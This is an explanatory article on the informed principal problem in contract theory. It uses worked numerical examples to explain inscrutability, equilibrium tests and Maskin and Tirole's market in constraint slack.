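# The Informed Principal Problem and the Use of Transparent Mechanisms in Contract Design

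## What the informed principal problem is

The informed principal problem is a problem in contract theory, the part of economics that studies agreements between parties who know different things. It arises when the party who writes the contract privately knows something that matters to the deal. In *Neo-Optimum*, Mylovanov and Tröger (2025) give the example of a seller who knows how good her product is and includes a warranty in the sales contract she offers to a buyer who does not. The buyer may pay more, partly because he values the protection and partly because he reasons that a seller of shoddy goods would be unlikely to offer it. The seller's earnings from the contract therefore depend on what the buyer concludes from seeing it, and she has to predict his conclusion when she writes it.

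Economists call the party who proposes a contract the principal (she) and the party who accepts or rejects it the agent (he). In many settings the principal is informed, meaning that she has private information when she proposes the contract. Mylovanov and Tröger (2009), in *Informed principal problems in generalized private values environments*, mention a seller who designs an auction while the bidders do not know what the goods cost her, a speculator who offers a bet based on private beliefs, and a winning bidder who sets the rules for reselling what she bought. Most of contract theory assumes that the principal has no private information, and nearly all the vocabulary comes from that simpler problem.

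### The ordinary problem

A firm can make a product of any quality q at a cost of q²/2. The buyer values each unit of quality at either 3 or 2, and the firm thinks the two equally likely. A party's private information is called his type, so this buyer has two possible types. If the firm could see the type, it would sell quality 3 for 9 to the high-value buyer and quality 2 for 4 to the low-value buyer, leaving neither any gain. But it cannot see the type, and if it offered both products, the high-value buyer would choose the cheaper one and gain 3 × 2 − 4 = 2.

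The firm does best to offer quality 3 for 8 and quality 1 for 2. The keen buyer gains 1 from either product, and by convention he takes the one meant for him. The other buyer breaks even on the cheap product and would lose 2 on the expensive one. The firm earns 2.5 on average, compared with 3.25 if it could see types. The offer has to satisfy incentive constraints, which require that no type gain by acting as another type would, and participation constraints, which require that the agent do at least as well as by refusing. The lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare solve the general version in the same way, by writing the constraints as inequalities, finding which ones bind, and maximising average profit.

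Instead of offering two products, the firm could haggle, or have the buyer answer a questionnaire and set the price by formula. A mechanism is any set of rules that turns the parties' messages into an outcome, such as a decision and a payment. An allocation specifies the outcome for each combination of types. There are too many mechanisms to search one by one, but the revelation principle makes the search unnecessary. It states that a direct mechanism, in which each party reports a type and has no reason to lie, can produce any allocation that rational behaviour produces under some mechanism.

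Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), shows how with an example. An object is worth 0 or 80 to its owner and 20 or 100 to a buyer, with each value equally likely. A mediator plans to ask both for their values and, whenever the buyer's is higher, to set the price halfway between the two. If the buyer is honest, an owner with value 0 earns (10 + 50)/2 = 30 on average by telling the truth and 90/2 = 45 by claiming 80, so the owner has a reason to lie. One possible result is that the owner always claims 80 and the buyer stays honest, so the object sells for 90 whenever the buyer values it at 100. The mediator could have written that result into the rules by ignoring the owner's report and having them trade at 90 if the buyer reports 100. Nobody gains by lying under these rules, because they already produce the outcome of the owner's profitable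 lie. The general proof applies the same method to any mechanism. The revelation principle requires commitment, according to the MIT notes, and it fails if the principal can renegotiate after hearing the report.

With a single agent and an uninformed principal, the modeller can replace any mechanism with a menu, a list of outcomes from which only the agent picks after the offer. Only the agent's messages affect the outcome, so each message leads to one outcome (possibly a lottery), and choosing a message is equivalent to choosing an outcome. *Common Agency with Informed Principals* (Galperti, 2012) credits this result, called the taxation principle, to Rochet and Guesnerie. The argument fails when the principal also has something to report, because the agent's message alone no longer determines the outcome.

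### When both parties know something

Suppose a warehouse owner needs a guard either by day or by night. She knows which, but the guard thinks the two are equally likely. The guard is either an early riser, for whom an hour's work costs 10 by day and 20 by night, or a late riser, for whom it costs 20 by day and 10 by night. The owner tells a go-between which shift she needs, and the guard separately tells the go-between which type he is. If the shift suits the type he reports, he works three hours for 60. Otherwise, he works one hour for 10. Hours at the wrong time are worthless to the owner, so she has no reason to misreport. She could get better terms, but these keep the arithmetic short. An early riser then faces the following gains and losses.

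| His report | She needs days | She needs nights | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Early riser" (honest) | 60 − 30 = 30 | 10 − 20 = −10 | 10 |
| "Late riser" (a lie) | 10 − 10 = 0 | 60 − 60 = 0 | 0 |

The contract gives him Bayesian incentives to be honest because, given what he believes about the owner, he does better on average by telling the truth. Dominant-strategy incentives require truth-telling to be his best choice whatever the other party's type. The contract does not provide these, because if he knew that she needed nights, he would rather lie and break even than tell the truth and lose 10. The contract satisfies his interim participation constraint, which holds on average over the principal's types, because he expects to gain 10. It violates his ex post participation constraint, which must hold for each of her types, because he loses 10 if she needs nights. The table for a late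 riser is the same with days and nights swapped.

This gap does not arise with one agent and a principal who has no private information, because there are no principal types to average over. It is common when both sides have private information. In Myerson's trading example, the plan that trades as often as incentives allow gives an owner with value 0 an average of 33.33 from either reporting honestly or claiming 80. If the owner learned beforehand that the buyer had reported 100, claiming 80 would yield 66.67 and honesty only 50.

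### Why optimising subject to constraints fails

Whether the guard signs and tells the truth depends on b, the probability he assigns to days. An honest early riser expects 30b − 10(1 − b) = 40b − 10, and a lie earns him nothing, so he signs and tells the truth only if b is at least 1/4. A late riser does so only if b is at most 3/4. In an ordinary problem, the modeller would take b as given and optimise subject to these two inequalities. Here, the guard settles on b after reading the contract, so b can depend on the contract the modeller is trying to choose.

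An offer could change the guard's belief about when the owner needs him. Suppose she proposes three hours' work, at whichever time she later names, for 80 by day or 10 by night. If the guard thinks day and night equally likely, he expects a fee of 45. Three hours' work also costs either kind of guard 45 on average, so he would just be willing to sign. But an owner who needs nights would gladly pay 10, while an owner who needs days would have to pay 80 and would rather have proposed the two fees the other way round. A guard who thinks this through concludes that the owner needs nights. He then expects to lose 50 if he is an early riser and 20 if he is a late riser, so he refuses.

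Myerson (1983), in *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal*, described a dilemma. To conceal what she knows, the principal must choose a mechanism in a way that does not depend on it, yet what she knows may influence which mechanism she prefers. If each type of principal offers the mechanism it prefers, the offer reveals the type, but if all types make the same offer, some must accept terms they would not have chosen. Mylovanov and Tröger (2013), in a paper of the same title, trace the conflict to the division of the surplus. Contracts differ in how much they leave to each type of principal, so the types disagree about which one to offer, but offering different contracts would remove the uncertainty they hoped to profit from. Myerson addresses the dilemma with the inscrutability principle, which lets one assume that all types offer the same mechanism and report what they know only within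 it.

Since the offer is a signal, the modeller has to analyse a game, and the standard solution is perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It specifies a plan of action for each party and a belief for each point at which a party has to move. At every such point, the plan must be the party's best course given the belief and the other party's plan. The beliefs must follow from the plans by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, wherever the rule applies. If the owner makes the same offer whatever she needs, the guard learns nothing from it and b stays at 1/2. If she makes it only when she needs nights, b falls to 0. If she makes an offer that the plans rule out, Bayes' rule does not apply, and the definition allows the guard to hold any belief.

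Mylovanov and Tröger point out in *Neo-Optimum* that this freedom can leave every type of principal stuck with one offer when all of them would be better off with another, because the other offer would make the agent pessimistic about the principal's type. They find this implausible, and much of the later literature looks for ways to rule it out.

The revelation principle still holds at any given belief, but a contract no longer corresponds to a fixed direct mechanism. Consider the earlier contract with fees of 60 and 10. At b = 1/2, an early riser whose owner turns out to need nights works one hour for 10. At b = 0, he claims to be a late riser, so every guard works three hours for 60. The allocation the contract produces thus depends on the belief, which depends on which types would offer the contract, which in turn depends on what the offer earns them. The principal therefore has no fixed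 set of constraints to optimise over.

### Private and common values

The owner's need affects the guard only through the hours he works and the fee he collects. This is a case of private values, meaning that the principal's information does not directly affect the agent's payoff. The same is true when a seller privately knows what it would cost her to part with her good, because the buyer cares only about the good and the price.

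Under common values, the principal's information directly affects the agent's payoff. For example, the principal might be a worker who knows whether her productivity is 10 or 20 and proposes a contract to an employer who does not. At a wage of 15, the employer gains 5 if her productivity is 20 and loses 5 if it is 10, even though the contract is the same. The seller with the warranty is another example, since the quality of the product affects the buyer's payoff.

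Beliefs about the principal matter under private values as well as common values, as the guard example shows. Under private values, the agent needs to guess the principal's type only to predict what she will say or choose inside the mechanism, such as which shift the owner will name. If she has nothing left to say or choose, as when a seller posts a price, the agent can ignore her type. Under common values, an employer considering a fixed wage still has to take the worker's type into account, because it affects his payoff directly.

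Myerson's 1983 paper covers both private and common values in one general theory and shows that a class of solutions, the neutral optima, always exists. Maskin and Tirole's *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal* (1990) assumes private values and models the relationship as a game in which the principal proposes a contract, the agent accepts or refuses it, and an accepted contract is carried out. It finds that in all but exceptional cases the principal does strictly better than if the agent knew her information. Maskin and Tirole's sequel, *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal, II* (1992), covers common values. It finds that the equilibrium outcomes are the allocations that leave every type of principal at least as well off as she would be under the best contract the agent would accept whatever he believed about her.

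A modeller who is mainly studying something else may want to avoid the informed principal problem. Zheng (2002), in *Optimal Auction with Resale*, did so by allowing only transparent mechanisms, whose outcome the principal cannot influence once she has offered them.

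## Setting up the game and reducing it to one offer

Without Zheng's restriction, the modeller has to treat the offer as a move in a game. With one principal and one agent, the game that Mylovanov and Tröger set out in 2009 runs as follows:

1. Chance draws a type for each party, and each party sees only their own.
2. The principal offers a mechanism.
3. The agent sees the offer and revises his belief about the principal's type.
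4. The agent accepts or refuses. If he refuses, a fixed disagreement outcome follows, such as no work and no pay.
5. If he accepts, both parties choose messages, and the mechanism turns the messages into an outcome.

The details vary across papers. Nishimura (2019), in *Informed Principal Problems in Bilateral Trading*, merges steps 4 and 5 by giving a buyer an extra message that always results in no trade. Mylovanov and Tröger (2026), in *Neutral Optimum in Private-Values Settings*, let the principal refuse her own mechanism too, so that no type of principal is worse off than with no deal.

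The principal writes the rules at step 2 and then plays under them at step 5. Without her second move, this would be an ordinary signalling game, in which an informed party makes one visible choice and the other party responds. Tisljar (2002), in *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal – Pure-Strategy Equilibria for a Common Value Model*, observes that most papers on informed principals study that simpler game, because they allow only contracts that leave the principal nothing to do once the agent has accepted.

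### What an equilibrium has to specify

A perfect Bayesian equilibrium of this game specifies which mechanism each type of principal offers. For every mechanism she could have offered, it also specifies what the agent would believe, whether he would accept, and what messages he and each type of principal would send. Most of this description concerns mechanisms that no type offers. If the warehouse owner always offers the same contract, for example, the modeller must still specify how the guard would react to any other.

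The agent may still hold any belief after such an offer, but Tisljar requires him to choose his message with the same belief he held when he accepted.

### Folding several offers into one

Different types of principal might make different offers, or one type might choose at random between two. Myerson's inscrutability principle lets the modeller ignore these possibilities, and the example of the warehouse owner shows why.

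Suppose an hour's work at the right time is worth 25 to the owner, a guard can work at most three hours, and early and late risers are equally common. Call the earlier contract, with three hours for 60 or one hour for 10, the matching contract. The owner earns 75 − 60 = 15 from it if her shift suits the guard and 25 − 10 = 15 if it does not. A second contract, the day contract, offers three hours by day for 60. An owner who needs days also earns 15 from it, but one who needs nights would pay 60 for work that is worth nothing to her.

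Suppose the owner who needs nights always offers the matching contract, and the owner who needs days offers each contract half the time. Of every four owners, on average, one needs days and offers the day contract, one needs days and offers the matching contract, and two need nights and offer the matching contract. A guard who sees the day contract is sure that the owner needs days. A guard who sees the matching contract puts the probability of days at 1/3. This lies between 1/4 and 3/4, so either kind of guard signs and reports his type honestly.

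Both types of owner can instead make the same offer: "Sign, and I will then choose between the day contract and the matching contract." The owner has the same two contracts to choose from, so she can choose as she did before. When the guard hears her choice, his belief moves to 1 or to 1/3, as it did with separate offers, and he behaves in the same way. Every owner and every guard gets the same hours and pay as before.

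The guard now has to decide whether to sign before he learns which contract he will work under. His expected gains are as follows.

| Guard | Day contract (probability 1/4) | Matching contract (probability 3/4) | Merged offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early riser | 30 | 3.33 | 10 |
| Late riser | 0 | 16.67 | 12.5 |

Each figure in the last column is the weighted average of the two before it. The guard was willing to sign each contract separately, so both of those figures are at least zero, and so is their average.

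The owner's announcement can also be dropped. In the direct version, she reports which shift she needs, and the guard reports his type without hearing her report. If she needs days, a coin toss decides which contract applies. Telling the truth was best for the guard under each contract, so it is also best on average. An early riser expects 10 from the truth and 7.5 from a lie, and a late riser expects 12.5 from the truth and 0 from a lie.

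The general proof has the same structure. Write b(t) for the agent's prior probability that the principal is of type t, and cₖ(t) for the probability that type t makes offer k. Offer k then has overall probability Pₖ, the sum of b(t)cₖ(t) over the types. The grand mechanism contains all the offers, with "no deal" in place of any the agent would have refused. If the agent expects Vₖ from offer k, given what he infers from it, he expects the sum of the PₖVₖ from the grand mechanism. Each Vₖ is at least zero, so the sum is too. The same argument applies to his gain from honesty. Each type of principal had already picked her favourite offer from the list, and the grand mechanism gives her the same list.

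The averaging works because the agent's payoff from refusing does not depend on his beliefs. Balzer and Schneider (2022), in *Mechanism Design with Informational Punishment*, consider cases in which refusal leads to a further game, such as a trial, and beliefs about the principal affect how that game goes. Suppose an agent expects 4 from a trial if he knows the principal's type and 6 if he does not, because she would litigate differently against an agent who knew. He accepts separate, revealing offers worth 5 to him. The merged offer is also worth 5, but he learns nothing from it, so he refuses it and goes to trial. Balzer and Schneider show that the principle holds again if the parties can store information and release a garbled version of it when someone refuses, for instance through attorneys instructed to disclose part of what they know if a settlement fails. An agent who refuses then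 learns as much as he would have from the separate offers. The principle can also fail when there are several principals.

### Composition-closedness

In *Neo-Optimum*, Mylovanov and Tröger restate the principle without mentioning mechanisms. They describe a problem by its feasible pairs, each consisting of a belief about the principal and a payoff for each of her types. A pair is feasible if some mechanism can yield those payoffs when the agent holds that belief.

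Take a finite list of feasible pairs (bₖ, Uₖ) and let each type of principal choose the pair that pays her most. If the choices fit the beliefs, the result is a composition of the pairs. It has a prior belief b, and its payoff for type t is the largest of the Uₖ(t). Fitting the beliefs means that Bayes' rule holds for any two types t′ and t″:

bₖ(t′) / bₖ(t″) = cₖ(t′)b(t′) / cₖ(t″)b(t″)

Here cₖ(t) is the probability that type t chooses pair k, and it can be positive only if no other pair gives her a higher payoff. A problem is composition-closed if every composition of feasible pairs is feasible.

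Their illustration has two types of principal. The payoffs (1, 0) are feasible when the agent is certain the principal is the first type, and (0, 2) are feasible when he is certain she is the second. The first type picks the first pair because she prefers 1 to 0, and the second type picks the second pair because she prefers 2 to 0. Each choice reveals the type, so the agent's beliefs are correct. Composition-closedness then requires (1, 2) to be feasible at every belief. In the warehouse, the day contract yields (15, −60) at belief 1 and the matching contract yields (15, 15) at belief 1/3. The merged offer delivers their composition, which is (15, 15) at belief 1/2.

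An ordinary signalling game need not have this property. A worker who signals her ability through years of schooling cannot put off choosing the number of years until an employer has hired her. The principal can delay her choice, because a contract may let her choose its terms after the agent has accepted. The warehouse owner has to name a contract, or at least a shift, after the guard signs. If the outcome depended only on the guard's messages, a single offer could not give day hours to an owner who needs days and night hours to an owner who needs nights. The grand mechanism is therefore not transparent in general, and a modeller who allows only transparent mechanisms cannot assume that all types of principal make the same offer.

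### Testing the offer against all the others

After the reduction, the modeller can describe any equilibrium by one allocation that satisfies the incentive and participation constraints at the prior belief, but many allocations that satisfy them are not equilibria. The remaining test, as Nishimura states it, is that for every other mechanism there must be some belief, and some equilibrium of that mechanism at that belief, in which no type of principal earns more than the allocation gives her. The same belief must deter every type, because the agent sees the offer but not the principal's type.

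The merged warehouse offer fails the test. It earns the owner 15, but she could instead offer 30 for three hours at the shift she needs. A guard whom the shift suits breaks even and signs, and the other kind refuses, so she earns 45 half the time, or 22.5 on average. The guard's belief about her cannot deter her, because she has nothing left to say after posting these terms. This problem did not show up in the merging argument because that argument compared the two original contracts only with each other.

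Suppose each type of owner posts the shift she needs for 30 and earns 22.5. She could instead offer a flat fee of 45 for three hours at whichever time she later names. If the guard thinks day and night are equally likely, the work costs him 45 on average, so both kinds of guard sign and the owner earns 30. But if he concludes from the flat fee that she needs days, a late riser expects the work to cost him 60 and refuses. Only early risers sign, and either type of owner earns half of 30, which is 15. Neither type then wants to offer the flat fee, and each keeps posting the shift she needs.

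Some equilibrium offers would not survive if the other party kept its prior belief after a deviation. Mylovanov and Tröger cite an example by Yilankaya (1999), in which a seller with a privately known cost posts the price that suits her cost. She could instead propose a double auction, in which buyer and seller both name prices. Some types of seller would switch to the auction if the buyer kept his prior belief, but none would if he then believed that her cost was the lowest possible.

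However, the posted contracts fail against at least one alternative offer. The owner could instead offer a contract for three hours' work at whichever time she later names. It pays 61 for one shift and 31 for the other, and the guard chooses which shift pays 61 before she names the time. An early riser, whose work costs him 30 by day and 60 by night, can put the 61 on nights and gain 1 either way. A late riser can do the same by putting it on days. Every guard therefore signs, whatever he believes about which time she will name. A guard of either kind who thinks days more likely than nights does best to put the 61 on days.

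| Guard's belief | Shift that pays 61 | Owner who needs days earns | Owner who needs nights earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days more likely | Day | 14 | 44 |
| Nights more likely | Night | 44 | 14 |
| Equally likely | Either | 14 to 44 | 58 minus the other's earnings |

At every belief, at least one type of owner earns 29 or more, which is more than 22.5. No belief can deter both types, so the posted contracts are not an equilibrium.

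Testing an allocation only against direct mechanisms is easier, but Tisljar warns that it removes some of the deviations the principal could try, even though it makes little difference to the offers she makes in equilibrium. A contract's direct version depends on the guard's belief. A modeller who fixed one direct version in advance for the contract with fees of 61 and 31 would therefore miss that, whatever the guard believes, some type of owner is tempted to offer this contract.

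Checking an allocation against every mechanism one at a time is impossible, and Mylovanov and Tröger wrote in 2013 that finding every equilibrium is typically infeasible. The usual approach is to find a property that guarantees an allocation is an equilibrium. Their 2009 paper contains a proof of this kind, which also supplies the agent's beliefs. For a given allocation and any finite mechanism M, the proof considers a small game in which each type of principal either collects her payoff from the allocation or proposes M, and the agent then responds to M. This game has an equilibrium because it is finite. In the original game, the proof has the agent react to M as he does in that equilibrium, with the same belief. If some type of principal gained by proposing M, there would be an allocation, feasible for the agent at that belief, that made some types better off and none worse off. An allocation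 that cannot be improved on in this way at any belief is therefore an equilibrium. Refinements such as Myerson's neutral optimum address the separate problem of choosing among several equilibria.

### When the game is not well defined

This assumes that each mechanism on offer has an equilibrium. Suppose a contract asks the guard to name a whole number n and pays him a bonus of 10 − 1/n. Whatever number he names, he would earn more by naming a larger one, so he has no best message and the contract has no equilibrium. Whether an equilibrium exists can also depend on the guard's beliefs. If the bonus is due only when the owner names nights, an equilibrium exists when the guard is certain that she needs days, because he then does not care which number he names. At any other belief, there is no equilibrium. An equilibrium of the whole game must specify how the parties would play after every possible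 proposal, so if the principal may propose such a contract, the whole game has no equilibrium.

A common remedy is to allow only mechanisms with finitely many messages, which always have an equilibrium if the parties may randomise. There are infinitely many such mechanisms, so the game as a whole remains infinite. The standard theorem that finite games have equilibria therefore does not apply to it, and the existence of an equilibrium needs a separate proof.

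Myerson chose the finite approach. Maskin and Tirole instead restricted the payoffs a mechanism can yield. In Mylovanov and Tröger's version, the principal's possible equilibrium payoffs at each belief must form a convex set, meaning one without gaps, and the collection of beliefs and payoffs must be closed and bounded. The contract with fees of 61 and 31 qualifies. The two owners' payoffs switch from (44, 14) to (14, 44) as the guard's belief passes 1/2. At exactly 1/2 he is indifferent and can produce every combination in between by randomising. Without these intermediate payoffs, there might be no belief consistent with the principal's choice of whether to propose the mechanism.

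The two classes of mechanism overlap, but neither contains the other. Some finite mechanisms have a few isolated equilibrium payoffs, for example when the parties are paid only if they choose the same word. Myerson allows these mechanisms, but Maskin and Tirole's condition excludes them unless the parties can toss a public coin to choose which equilibrium to play. Myerson's framework has finitely many basic outcomes, so it excludes models in which a payment can be any amount of money. The choice of class affects which alternatives an allocation has to withstand, so a modeller should say which one is in use. All types can make the same offer in either class.

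Continuous types, such as a cost that can be any number between 0 and 1, often simplify the algebra, because the modeller can integrate over incentive constraints instead of comparing types pair by pair. But a direct mechanism then has infinitely many messages, so a rule that admits only finite mechanisms would exclude the direct mechanisms that the reduction produces. Mylovanov and Tröger concede that with such types there is no natural set of mechanisms to allow and no obvious definition of equilibrium, and they treat the game only as an informal interpretation of their results.

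Bayes' rule is also hard to apply, because each type might make a different offer, and every single offer then has probability zero. Tisljar therefore requires beliefs to be correct across sets of offers rather than for each offer. The agent must also be able to compute his expected payoff, which he cannot do if the principal's messages vary too erratically with her type. Under conditions that rule this out, Tisljar proves a version of the inscrutability principle for any distribution of the principal's type. The result covers only agents without private information and equilibria in which nobody randomises and the agents accept. Tisljar also points out that several applied papers with continuous types, including Yilankaya's, rely on solution concepts that Myerson or Maskin and Tirole had defined only for finitely many types.

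## Finding what the principal gains from the agent's uncertainty

The warehouse owner earned 22.5 by posting the shift she needed. She would have earned 30 by offering a flat fee without revealing the shift, provided the guard still thought day and night were equally likely. A smaller, invented example makes it easier to see where such a gain comes from.

### The two-project example

A principal wants either project A or project B, with equal probability. The project she wants is worth 10 to her and the other is worth nothing. The agent can carry out one project. If he is type a, A costs him nothing and B costs him 1. If he is type b, the costs are reversed. His two types are also equally likely and are independent of which project she wants. Payoffs are quasi-linear (money enters them one for one), so both parties are risk neutral in money.

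Suppose first that the agent knows she wants A. Type a would do A for nothing, but type b must be paid 1. If she pays 1, both accept and she earns 9. If she pays nothing, only type a accepts, and she earns 10 half the time, or 5 on average.

She could also try to separate the two types by offering A for no pay, or a coin toss between the projects for 0.5. Type a takes the first offer, because the toss would cost him as much as it pays. Type b takes the second. But the toss gives her the wrong project half the time, so she earns 10 from type a and only 4.5 from type b, an average of 7.25. Tosses weighted more towards A earn her between 7.25 and 9. Her public-information payoff, what she would earn if the agent knew her type, is therefore 9. By symmetry, it is also 9 if she wants B.

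Now suppose the principal makes the same offer whichever project she wants. She offers the agent 0.5 and, once he accepts, names the project he must carry out. This is an option contract, which lets the principal pick among listed outcomes after the agent has accepted. The agent learns nothing from the offer, so whether he is type a or type b, he expects a cost of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the fee just covers his average cost. He reports nothing, so he has no opportunity to lie. The principal would lose 0.5 by naming the project she doesn't want, but earns 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 by naming the one she does, which is more than the 9 she could get by revealing her wish.

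This outcome is an equilibrium. Whichever project the principal wants, it costs the agent 0.5 on average over his two types, so the two parties' combined payoff is at most 9.5 on average. Since the agent will not accept an expected loss, no mechanism can give one type of principal more than 9.5 without giving the other type less, whatever he believes about which project she wants. By the argument in the previous section, an allocation is an equilibrium if it meets this condition for every belief the agent might have.

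### Who lends what to whom

The extra 0.5 comes from the agent's participation constraints. The table shows what he gains under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Agent | She wants A | She wants B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He knows her wish and gets 1 | Type a | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| | Type b | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Option contract for 0.5 | Type a | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| | Type b | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

When the agent knows that the principal wants A, she has to pay 1 because of type b, which leaves type a with a gain of 1. Economists call the amount by which a constraint is more than satisfied its slack. The principal can't use this slack, because if she offered type a less, he would claim to be type b. A principal who wants B faces the same problem with the agent's types reversed, so she has slack of 1 with type b and none with type a.

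If the agent does not know which type of principal he faces, only his average gain matters, and that average is 0.5 for both of his types. Either type of principal can then cut the fee by 0.5. It is as if the principal who wants A lent 0.5 of her slack with agent type a to the principal who wants B, and borrowed 0.5 of slack with agent type b in return. The agent accepts a loss if the principal names the inconvenient project because he gains as much if she names the other.

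The general rule is short. Let b(t) be the probability the agent assigns to type t of the principal. Let Uᵢ(t) be what agent type i gains from honesty when he faces t, and Uᵢⱼ(t) what he gains by claiming to be type j. His participation and incentive constraints are

Σ b(t) Uᵢ(t) ≥ 0 and Σ b(t) [Uᵢ(t) − Uᵢⱼ(t)] ≥ 0,

where the sums run over the principal's types. If he knew her type, every term would have to be at least zero by itself.

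How much slack one type of principal can lend another depends on their probabilities. If one type has probability 3/4 and the other 1/4, each unit of slack the common type gives up provides three units for the rare type.

Private values make this pooling possible. Mylovanov and Tröger (2026) write that the agents care only about the allocation averaged over the principal's types, not which type implements what. To the agent in the example, the option contract is an equal chance of either project for a fee of 0.5. Under common values, he would also need to know which type offered what.

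The principal can also gain by relaxing the agent's incentive constraints. Suppose she lets the agent decide, before she names the project, which one pays 1 and which pays nothing. Type a puts the 1 on B, type b puts it on A, and both break even whichever project she names. She pays 1 or 0 with equal chance, so she again earns 9.5 on average. The agent never loses, so his participation constraint holds ex post. His incentive constraint holds only on average, because if type a knew that she wanted A, he would put the 1 on A and keep it. If she had to satisfy both constraints ex post, she would earn only 9.

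Mylovanov and Tröger's 2013 paper cites results for models with linear payoffs and independent private values, where dominant-strategy incentives can replace Bayesian incentives. In those models, the principal therefore needs only the slack in the participation constraints. The fixed fee of 0.5 is the contract of that kind here.

Mylovanov and Tröger published an example with the same structure in 2009. Two partners, the principal and the agent, own equal stakes in a company. Each stake is worth 0 or 3 to the principal and 1 or 2 to the agent, whose two values are equally likely. If the agent knew the principal's value, she would sell at 1 or buy at 2 and earn 1 either way. If he does not know it, she can name one price and keep the right to decide afterwards whether to buy or sell at it. When he thinks her two values are equally likely, a price of 1.5 earns her 1.5 whichever value she has,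 and he breaks even on average.

Any price between 1 and 2 is also an equilibrium in that example, but a low price favours the type who buys and a high price favours the type who sells. The fees in the two-project example can vary in the same way. A fee of 0 for A and 1 for B also gives both types of agent an average profit of zero, and the principal gets 10 if she wants A and 9 if she wants B. If she is more likely to want one project than the other, a fee of 0.5 no longer covers the costs of both types of agent.

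### An economy in slack

Maskin and Tirole developed this lending into a full theory in 1990. They set up an imaginary economy in which the different types of principal trade units of slack on the agent's participation and incentive constraints. Their main result is that the equilibrium allocations of the game between principal and agent are the Walrasian equilibria of this economy. In a Walrasian equilibrium, each trader buys what she likes best within her budget, and prices make total demand equal total supply.

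Write r for the amount by which a type of principal may fall short on a participation constraint and c for the amount by which she may fall short on an incentive constraint. A negative number means that she over-fulfils the constraint and lends the excess. Let V(t, r, c) be the most that type t can earn with those allowances. Each type starts with none, which corresponds to an agent who knows her type. At prices ρ and γ she solves

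maximise V(t, r, c) subject to ρr + γc ≤ 0,

and the market clears if r and c each average zero over the principal's types, weighted by the agent's belief. Cella (2006), in *Informed Principal with Correlation*, describes the known-type case as autarchy, an economy without trade. The market opens only when the agent's constraints have to hold in expectation and no longer for each type of principal.

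In the two-project example, slack with type a and slack with type b trade one for one. Suppose a principal who wants A and pays a single fee borrows r with type b and lends r with type a. Her fee must be at least 1 − r for type b and at least r for type a, so she trades 0.5, which minimizes the larger of the two. The other principal does the reverse, so the market clears. Slack on the incentive constraints has a price of zero, which is why the contract that lets the agent place the 1 earns no more than the fixed fee.

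Three features of the market explain why it predicts the outcome of a game even though nobody trades in it.

Each type can choose not to trade and pay nothing, so she earns at least her public-information payoff. All types face the same prices and start with the same endowment, so each could have bought what another type bought. No type therefore gains by claiming to be another, and the principal's own incentive constraints are satisfied automatically.

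The third feature concerns deviations, and it follows from an argument in Mylovanov and Tröger's 2009 proof. Suppose that at some belief, not necessarily the prior, another mechanism made one type better off and none worse off. The type who gained would have to be using a bundle of slack that cost more than zero at the equilibrium prices, since otherwise she would have bought it already. No other type could be using a bundle that cost less than zero, because she could have spent the remainder and done better. The average cost of the bundles would then be positive. But the agent's constraints at that belief require the average shortfall on each constraint to be zero or less, so the average cost cannot be positive, and no such mechanism exists. This is the familiar argument that a competitive market leaves no gains from trade unexploited, except that here the same prices rule out improvements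 at every belief the agent might form.

Maskin and Tirole show that an equilibrium exists and is Pareto optimal for the types of principal, so no type can gain without another losing. They also show that it is generically locally unique, meaning that for all but exceptional parameter values there is no other equilibrium close by. They find that the principal generically does strictly better than when the agent knows her type, because the types gain from trading in the market unless they value the goods in the same proportions.

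### Why risk aversion makes the types trade

The shadow price of a constraint is the principal's gain per unit of slack when the slack is small. Cella uses shadow prices to test whether different types of principal can gain by trading slack. Suppose type t has shadow prices ρₜ and γₜ when the agent knows her type. Small amounts of slack r and c on the corresponding constraints then change her payoff by roughly ρₜr + γₜc. Two types can both gain from trade if the ratio γₜ/ρₜ differs between them.

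In the two-project example, the shadow prices differ as much as possible. For the principal who wants A, a unit of slack with type b is worth 1, because it cuts the fee by 1, while a unit with type a is worth nothing. For the principal who wants B, the values are reversed.

In Maskin and Tirole's model, a risk-neutral principal gains nothing by concealing her type, because every type values slack on the agent's constraints in the same ratio. The agent has either low or high costs, and the same two constraints bind for every type of principal: the high-cost agent must be willing to accept, and the low-cost agent must not want to pose as the high-cost one. A unit of slack on the participation constraint lets the principal pay both agents 1 less, since posing as the high-cost agent then also pays 1 less. A unit of slack on the incentive constraint lets her pay 1 less to the low-cost agent only.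 The first is worth 1 to her and the second is worth p, the probability that the agent has low costs. The ratio is p for every type, so the types have no reason to trade slack with each other. Concealment also gains nothing in many of the quasi-linear models covered by *Optimal Auction Design and Irrelevance of Privacy of Information* (Mylovanov and Tröger, 2008).

A risk-averse principal values extra money more when she has less. The value of slack therefore depends on how her income varies with the agent she meets, and this pattern can differ between types of principal.

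A client needs a contractor for a job that costs the contractor either 1 or 5, with equal chance. The client is equally likely to be steady or exposed. A steady client gets 15 from the job whoever does it. An exposed client has a deadline and gets 25 from the low-cost contractor, who is also faster, but only 10 from the high-cost one. Her utility is the logarithm of her net income, so she prefers whichever pair of equally likely incomes has the larger product. If the contractor knows which type of client he faces, each type pays 5, since she cannot risk a refusal that would leave her with nothing. The steady client then nets 10 from either contractor, and the exposed client nets 20 from the low-cost contractor and 5 from the high-cost one, so the product is 100 for both types.

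With logarithmic utility, a small extra unit of money is worth 1/w to a client with income w. The shadow prices are as follows.

| Client | Participation slack | Incentive slack |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | ½(1/10 + 1/10) = 0.1 | ½(1/10) = 0.05 |
| Exposed | ½(1/20 + 1/5) = 0.125 | ½(1/20) = 0.025 |

The steady client will give up a unit of participation slack for anything more than two units of incentive slack, and the exposed client will offer as many as five. The market clears at three units of incentive slack per unit of participation slack, with the steady client giving up 2.5 units of participation slack and receiving 7.5 units of incentive slack. The resulting fees are as follows.

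| Client | Fee to low-cost contractor | Fee to high-cost contractor | Net incomes | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0 | 7.5 | 15 and 7.5 | 112.5 |
| Exposed | 10 | 2.5 | 15 and 7.5 | 112.5 |

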